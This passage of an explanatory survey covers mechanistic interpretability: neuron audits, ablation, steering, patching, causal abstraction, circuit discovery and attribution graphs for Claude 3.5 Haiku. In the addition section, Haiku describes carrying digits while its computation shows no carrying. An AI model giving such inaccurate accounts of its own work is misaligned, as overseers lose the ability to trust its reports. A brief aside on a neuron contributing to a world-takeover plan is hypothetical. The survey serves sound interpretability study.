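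Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he assesses each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Where a pole seems to mix several jobs, he usually explains them as offshoots of one original job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

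The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that some people, including staff at OpenAI, greeted the essay as a historic breakthrough, and that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

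*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. GPT-2 XL, the model in the OpenAI project, allows a better comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The network hasn't changed, so the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

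The standard is hard to settle, because someone who looks hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included. A good check on a description is whether it predicts new activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that accompanied the essay, reports this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents described each neuron studied, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time, though the test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. More impressively, the descriptions helped the researchers write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers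 accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Other researchers have also found support for studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported in January that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the token "John" more likely in response to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Bible, where John is the writer of the fourth Gospel. Whether "John" counts as one concept or two here again depends on the standard used. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

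Superposition may occur elsewhere in a network even if most of its neurons turn out to be readable. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Two perpendicular features can each use the same two neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic without any superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. If a layer has 16,384 neurons, each with a distinct function and its own output direction, those directions must overlap in a residual stream with perhaps 4,096 entries.

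The number of neurons is another obstacle. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero among the neurons they tested, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post is its pseudonymous author's first on LessWrong, and it doesn't test how readable the neurons are.

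With that many neurons active on each token, researchers might label every one correctly and still not know the algorithm. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but miss what it does in combination with others. In his example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks.

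## Testing representations by intervention

A network may never use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to reading the ripples after block letters are thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out what word the letters spelled, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Testing whether a network uses the information requires an intervention.

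This approach draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed.

### Ablation and steering

To ablate a component, researchers run the model on a prompt, then run it again on the same prompt with the component's output replaced. Zero is the simplest replacement, but if the output is normally around 5, a zero may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the component's function. The component's average output, or its output on another prompt, is usually closer to the values later layers receive in an unmodified run.

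Ablating whole neurons is a crude test when a network spreads information over many of them. Iterative nullspace projection instead removes one kind of information from a vector. Take the linear probe from the previous section, with weights w = (1.5, −1, 0), and the activation h = (2, 1, 3). Researchers subtract the part of h that lies along w:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w = (2, 1, 3) - \frac{2}{3.25}(1.5, -1, 0) \approx (1.08, 1.62, 3)$$

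After researchers remove the direction that a probe uses to detect a property, the probe gives the same probability for every input. A new probe might still find the property in another direction, so they train one, remove its direction too, and repeat. If the model then gets worse at a task, it was probably using the property.

Subtracting twice as much gives (0.15, 2.23, 3), which the probe classifies as the opposite of the original. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that applied this kind of reversal to BERT, an early language model. In "The keys that the man lost are rusty", the verb "are" should agree with "keys". If the model wrongly treats "are" as part of the clause "that the man lost", it should be more likely to match the verb to "man". The researchers edited the verb's vector to place it inside or outside the clause, and predicted more errors when it was inside and fewer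 when it was outside. Millière and Buckner think the results confirm that BERT uses clause boundaries to choose verbs. A predicted pattern of errors is better evidence than a general loss of accuracy, because almost any damage could lower accuracy.

Steering adds information. Researchers choose a vector v, often the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another, and add it at some strength α:

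$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a number α, to a model's activations. If v is computed from activations on formal and informal letters, and adding it makes the model's writing more formal, then v can influence formality. But the model may not normally use v to control formality, especially if α is far larger than the values that occur naturally along v. Concept injection, a method used in tests of introspection, is also a form of steering.

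### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model produced on a different prompt. Researchers first run a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and save the activations. They then run a corrupted prompt, "The capital of Germany is". Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one of its activations with the corresponding saved one.

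Let M be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Berlin". These figures are invented:

| Run | M |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt (France) | 6 |
| Corrupted prompt (Germany) | −4 |
| Corrupted prompt, with the clean layer-10 vector at the country's name | 3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt, with the clean layer-10 vector at "of" | −4 |

The share of the effect that the patch at the country's name restores is

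$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{3.5 - (-4)}{6 - (-4)} = 0.75$$

The patch at "of" cannot restore anything, because "of" comes before the country's name and its vector is the same in both runs. Researchers repeat the test for each layer and position. If patching the country's name works only in early layers, and patching the last word works only in later ones, attention has probably moved the information from the country's name to the last word.

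The corrupted prompt determines what the test can find. Both prompts ask for a capital, so patching between them can't locate the part of the model that represents the request for a capital. "The currency of France is" would be a better corrupted prompt for that.

Barez and colleagues point out that the formula becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar scores. If M is 1 on the clean prompt, 0.8 on the corrupted one and 1.4 after patching, the share is 3, and a few such cases can dominate an average. Some researchers now use a version whose value always lies between 0 and 1.

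### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Barez and colleagues measure the two separately. For a set of components S,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{S replaced})}{M(\text{normal})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{everything except S replaced})}{M(\text{normal})}$$

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, bring the country's name to the last position. The scores for head A depend on how the model combines the two:

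| How the model uses the heads | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both heads | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, a researcher who ablated only one head at a time would conclude that neither head matters. The France patch is closer to a test of sufficiency, although the rest of the network can still respond to the patched vector.

A component may also be necessary for nearly everything the model does, like the transistors that every game needed in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study. Specificity is the effect on the target task divided by the total effect on the target and control tasks. An ablation that lowers M by 6 on capitals and by 1 on each of two control tasks has a specificity of 0.75, while one that lowers M by 6 on all three has a specificity of 0.33. Barez and colleagues also compare each ablation with removing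 random components of the same size, since deleting any 20 heads might do some damage.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about the steps of the computation. Researchers write down a candidate algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether changing that part has the same effect on the network's output as changing the variable has on the algorithm's output.

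One candidate algorithm for prompts such as "(2+3)×4=" first calculates the sum, S = 2 + 3 = 5, and then multiplies it by 4. Suppose researchers think the network's layer-12 vector at the closing bracket represents S. To test this, they run a second prompt, "(6+1)×5=", and copy its layer-12 vector at the closing bracket into the first run. In the algorithm, changing S from 5 to 7 and keeping the multiplier at 4 gives 28. The network agrees with the algorithm if it also answers 28. This test is demanding because 28 is not the right answer to either prompt.

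Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Here are four swaps with invented results:

| First prompt | Prompt that supplies the sum | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2+3)×4 | (6+1)×5 | 7×4 = 28 | 28 |
| (1+1)×9 | (3+5)×2 | 8×9 = 72 | 72 |
| (4+2)×3 | (2+2)×7 | 4×3 = 12 | 18 |
| (7+1)×2 | (4+5)×3 | 9×2 = 18 | 18 |

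The accuracy is 75%. In the third swap, the network still gave its original answer. Millière and Buckner say that at 100% the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and that a lower score measures how well it approximates the network. Researchers should avoid pairs of prompts with the same sum, because a network would get those right even if swaps never changed its answers.

Even a score of 100% would leave another explanation open. The vector at the bracket might carry 6 and 1 separately, and the network might add them later, or multiply each by 4 and then add. A swap would produce 28 in each case. To check, researchers could look for a part of the vector that carries only the first number. If they can change the 2 to 6 without changing the 3, and the network answers (6+3)×4 = 36, then it hasn't reduced the two numbers to their sum at that point.

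Finding part of a vector usually means finding a direction in it. Distributed alignment search learns the directions by training a matrix W that converts activations into new coordinates. It copies some of those coordinates from one run to the other and converts the result back:

$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left((I - D)\,W h_{\text{first}} + D\,W h_{\text{second}}\right)$$

I is the identity matrix, and D has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to copy and zeros everywhere else. Training adjusts W, but not the network's own weights, until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs of prompts. They usually keep W linear, because a flexible enough conversion could match any network to any algorithm.

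### Right answers by the wrong route

An intervention can create an activation that the model would never produce. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that steering with average differences, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

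This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues also built a three-neuron network in which steering succeeds for the wrong reason. The network assigns an input to class A if the neurons' values add up to more than zero. The steering vector is the average class A activation minus the average class B activation.

| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
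|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both class B inputs to class A. It moves the first only by activating neuron 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the network's decisions would count this as a success. One remedy is to move each steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. Here that brings the total back to zero for both inputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the network recognises class A. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to distributed alignment search to keep changed activations close to natural ones. On a 7-billion-parameter language model,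 a small penalty made the activations more natural without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They warn that this reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

Patching a single direction can change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, even when the direction seems to carry the right information. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the right pronoun is "he" and −1 when it is "she", but later layers ignore it. The second is zero on every prompt, but later layers would say "he" if it were positive. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a "he" prompt, (1, 0), to a "she" prompt, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1), and the answer changes to "he". The patch takes the difference between the prompts from a coordinate the model doesn't use and writes part of it to one that doesn't normally vary. Makelov and colleagues constructed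 such a case in 2023, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often it happens in practice.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt, then disabled them to see which interventions depended on them. They trained distributed alignment search on the altered models to change "he" to "she" or the reverse. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the search's successes came mainly through them, compared with 6 to 25% when the pathways kept every neuron within its range. On a second task, matching verbs to subjects, the search made little use of the pathways in GPT-2 but used them more in the larger models.

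Measuring how far a patched activation was from natural ones didn't expose these false successes, which on the pronoun task tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. A better test was to limit every later neuron to its normal range for the answer given and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. But this test was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. In GPT-2, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, penalising unusual activations in later layers during the search cut those pathways' share of successes on the pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

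In unaltered models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These checks would have missed almost all pathways that use only unusual combinations, so they don't show that ordinary patching is free of the problem.

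Ablation can understate a component's contribution because other components may compensate for its removal, which is called the hydra effect. Suppose head A adds 3 to the model's preference for the right answer, a later head B adds 1, and everything else adds 2, for a total of 6. When researchers remove A, B adds 3 instead of 1, so the total falls only to 5. If they hold B at its original value while they remove A, the total falls to 3. The drop of 1 measures how much the model as a whole depends on A, and the drop of 3 measures A's direct contribution. Researchers should report both and also try removing A and B together.

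Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose researchers add a vector that they think represents "this statement is false", and the model answers "No" when they ask whether it is true that Paris is in France. The vector may only make the word "No" more likely. To check, they can ask whether it is false that Paris is in France. The model should answer "Yes" if it now treats the statement as false, but it will still answer "No" if the vector only favours that word. Researchers can also try random vectors of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction may disrupt an answer.

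### The interventionist case

Millière and Buckner argue that intervention is the best way to settle disputes about what language models can do. These disputes are about what causes a model's outputs, and behaviour alone often leaves several possible causes open. They point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that calling the model a next-token predictor or a series of matrix multiplications doesn't help, because that description fits every candidate cause. An intervention can distinguish between the candidates when they would lead to different results.

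They also adopt three conditions for saying that an activation represents something. It must carry information about that thing, it must affect the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be able to misrepresent. A probe can test only the first. The France patch is evidence for the second, since the model used the patched vector to answer a question about capitals. Researchers could test the third by looking at the model's natural mistakes. If a model confuses Niger with Nigeria, and its activation at the name "Niger" matches its activation for Nigeria, then the activation has misrepresented the country and the model should answer with Nigeria's capital.

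Millière and Buckner add that the change in behaviour must fit the hypothesis and must not be explainable as a mere disturbance. Liu and Chen's results show that this is hard to establish, because the planted pathways produced exactly the predicted answers. Interventions can still provide evidence, but getting the predicted answer is not enough on its own. Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their interventions move activations from natural ones, and to repeat them in different contexts, because a change that is harmless in one context may alter the answer in another. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that the effect stays the same when the prompt is reworded. They also ask for results across varied inputs, with estimates of uncertainty, to discourage researchers from reporting only the examples that worked.

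In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against treating internal and behavioural evidence as rivals. An internal part helps to explain a model only once researchers have shown how it affects the output, so every intervention depends on a behavioural test. Careful studies of where a model fails can also suggest which algorithm to look for. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. In the arithmetic example, a successful swap of S would support the claim that the network adds before it multiplies. To find out how it adds, researchers would need a more detailed algorithm and another set of swaps.

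## Tracing an answer through the computational graph

Patching one vector tests one step of a computation. To explain a whole answer, researchers must find every step that matters and how those steps connect. Even a small model has too many candidates to test by hand. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 32,000 connections, or edges, at the level of attention heads and feed-forward steps.

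### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known early circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score is 3.56 higher on average.

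Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything that depends on a head, whereas path patching changes the head's output only along a chosen route, such as the direct one to the final scores, while the other heads still receive the original. The replacement values came from the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that route had carried information about the names. The researchers then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found, and so on back to the prompt.

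They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", register that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Do the same job, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
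| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names and make them less likely |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

In effect, the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and gives the one that is left. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. The induction heads help supply that position, although such heads usually continue repeated sequences, so identifying a head's type is not enough to establish what it does in a particular circuit.

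Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F is the average preference for the right name when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value across sentences with three unrelated names.

The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Here the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference.

The circuit is complete if it still matches the model after researchers remove the same heads from both. For every set of heads K in the circuit, the following should be small:

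$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

If a model has two routes to the answer, either of which is enough, a circuit containing only one of them is still perfectly faithful. But when researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. Something like this happened with the name movers. Removing all of them lowered the model's preference by only 5%, which led Wang and colleagues to discover the backup heads. Their final circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random heads or whole groups from both, but when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference.

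The circuit is minimal if every head in it matters. For each head v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a difference:

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

Every head passed, but for some the difference was only about 1% of the original preference.

A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1 but was much less complete. Anyone who tested only faithfulness would therefore have preferred the worse explanation.

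If the model rules out whichever name occurs twice, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". This is good evidence for the general procedure, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the test without the circuit. They also left the feed-forward steps unexplained. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but the model couldn't do the task when they were all removed.

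### Automated circuit search

All that patching took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output with the full graph G and tries to remove each incoming edge by giving it the value it would have on a corrupted prompt. If H is what remains of the graph, ACDC permanently removes edge e when

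$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

D_KL, the KL divergence, measures how far the remaining graph's output probabilities are from the full model's, and the researcher chooses the threshold τ. With τ = 0.01, ACDC would remove an edge if doing so raised the divergence from 0.050 to 0.053, but keep it if the divergence rose to 0.090. ACDC then does the same for the nodes that still feed into the output, and continues back to the prompt.

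ACDC kept 68 edges in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC did less well on the indirect-object task, where it tended to miss the negative name movers because removing them helps the model choose the right name. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, it found the exact circuit when it replaced values with zeros but did badly when it used values from corrupted prompts.

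ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation:

$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching takes only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Surprisingly, Syed, Rager and Conmy found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that its estimates identified circuits better than ACDC, which measures the effects directly. They suggested using attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges.

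The estimate can be badly wrong when the output does not change in a straight line with the activation. Suppose the model sets negative values of an activation to zero, and the activation changes from −1 to 3. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. The gradient is 1 for three-quarters of the way from −1 to 3, so its average is 0.75, and multiplying that by the change of 4 gives the true effect of 3. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes versions of attribution patching that average gradients this way.

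Researchers now compare such methods on a shared benchmark introduced in *MIB* (2025), which notes that exact patching becomes impractical as models grow. The benchmark's two main scores measure how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the full model. Both measure faithfulness, so a circuit could score well and still leave out a backup route. Arora and colleagues tested a modified gradient method called RelP on Llama 3.1 and found that it worked well for scoring edges, although they reported results only for its best variant. The original benchmark treats whole attention heads and feed-forward steps as nodes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) adds neurons and sparse-autoencoder features, along with four tasks on matching verbs to subjects.

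### Building an attribution graph

A circuit made of attention heads shows where a computation happens but reveals little about what information passes along each edge, and one head may perform many unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic that uses features as nodes and explains the model's computation on one prompt at a time.

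The researchers first train a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces an activation from a few features, whereas a transcoder uses features to predict a feed-forward step's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^k$$

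Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^\ell$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features can write to many layers. On a prompt that ends with "Copenhagen", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer. If the model does build up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the shorter graph does not show it.

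Next, the researchers build a replacement model by using the transcoder's predictions in place of the feed-forward steps. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they make a local replacement model, which reuses the attention patterns and the divisors that rescale the residual stream from the original model's run, and corrects for the transcoder's errors in that run. For example, if the true feed-forward output is (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.4, 1.2), they add the difference, (0.6, −0.2), to the prediction.

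These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and which nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. With the errors added back, the local replacement matches the original's output exactly on that prompt. But it is constructed to match, so the match is no evidence that it works in the same way.

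Because the attention patterns and divisors are frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is just a multiplication. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and through the attention heads. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with strength 3 and weight 0.4, and an error node that contributes −0.2. The edges are 2, 1.2 and −0.2, for a total input of 3. If the threshold is below 3, the feature becomes active.

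Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers ignore the signs and convert each node's incoming edges to shares that sum to one. If A is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose node X supplies half of node Y's input, and the output gets 0.4 of its input from Y and 0.1 directly from X. X's influence on the output is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. Removing the least influential nodes typically shrinks the graph to a tenth of its size and lowers the share of behaviour it explains by about 20%.

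People then label the remaining features from the passages that activate them and the tokens they promote, and group similar features by hand. Grouping is necessary because features are often narrower than the concept of interest. Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5.

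The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test its predictions in the original model. Researchers usually reverse a group of features, giving each the negative of its normal strength, and see how other features and the answer change. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the results. But their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some earlier features will change as the graph predicts. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

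The researchers got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The three cases below are among the successes, and all come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

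The attribution graph contains the two-step route. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these and the "say a capital" features together promote "Austin". Reversing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Reversing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

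Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce that answer, so this is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state.

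The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the experiments don't establish how much each route normally contributes. Some swaps, particularly those where the replacement wasn't a US state, needed much stronger changes than others, so they are weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that predicts one token at a time could write most of the second line without planning its ending, then choose a rhyme at the last word.

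Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", several words before the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".

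The researchers also added a "green" feature from another poem while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. A feature that simply made the model more likely to say "green" should also have worked closer to the end of the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

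These experiments show that the features influence the ending and the words leading up to it. Because the new ending doesn't rhyme, they don't show how the model chooses between possible rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning an ending.

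### Adding 36 and 59

For "36+59=", the graph contains two main parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other works out that the last digit is 5, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The features for pairs of digits seem to be necessary because a single feature's input, before the threshold, is a contribution f from the first number plus a contribution g from the second. Suppose one feature, with its threshold at zero, had to detect every sum equal to 5. Then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) would both have to be positive. But their total equals that of f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of those would also be positive, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model can avoid this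 by detecting particular combinations first and then merging them.

Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results are good evidence that the two routes are separable, but the graph doesn't fully show how they combine.

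The same feature is useful outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The mismatch is good evidence that the explanation did not accurately describe the computation, although the error nodes could still hide a carrying step.

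The graph shows the connections between rules of thumb like those Nikankin and colleagues found. Ameisen and colleagues think their results are also broadly consistent with the rival account, in which the model adds by rotation, but some features don't fit it, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

In both the Dallas and addition cases, the model uses several routes at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this mixing of different mechanisms is one way language models differ from human thinkers. They conclude that asking which mechanisms a model uses for a task is more useful than asking whether language models in general rely on shallow patterns.

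### Open models and missing attention

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments without the model's weights, but they can use the method on open models. Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed Anthropic's free library for this, *circuit-tracer*. It computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users change features to test them, according to its PyPI page. Anthropic has used it to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published further replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. This work makes the method easier to check, but it can't confirm that Haiku itself adds or rhymes in the way described.

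Researchers also disagree about whether transcoders are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoder features were easier to interpret than individual neurons and gave better graphs. Arora and colleagues found neurons just as sparse and built circuits from them instead. Neurons are part of the original model, so using them avoids having to train a transcoder and the errors it introduces.

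Freezing attention is a more serious limitation for some prompts. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked its answer, "B", to the "B" beside 1945. It didn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year. Further experiments identified three features that mark the correct option and affect the answer, but didn't show how attention uses them.

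Ameisen and colleagues proposed dividing each attention score among pairs of features, and Kamath and colleagues later did this for the Aunt Sally prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also suggested that training a replacement for the attention layers, as they did for the feed-forward steps, might make these interactions easier to trace.

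## How reliable and how complete the methods are

An attribution graph has error nodes, which mark the parts of a computation it can't explain. Methods can also fail in ways their output doesn't show, such as by finding structure in a network that has learned nothing, or by producing one explanation when thousands of others would have passed the same tests.

### The dead salmon

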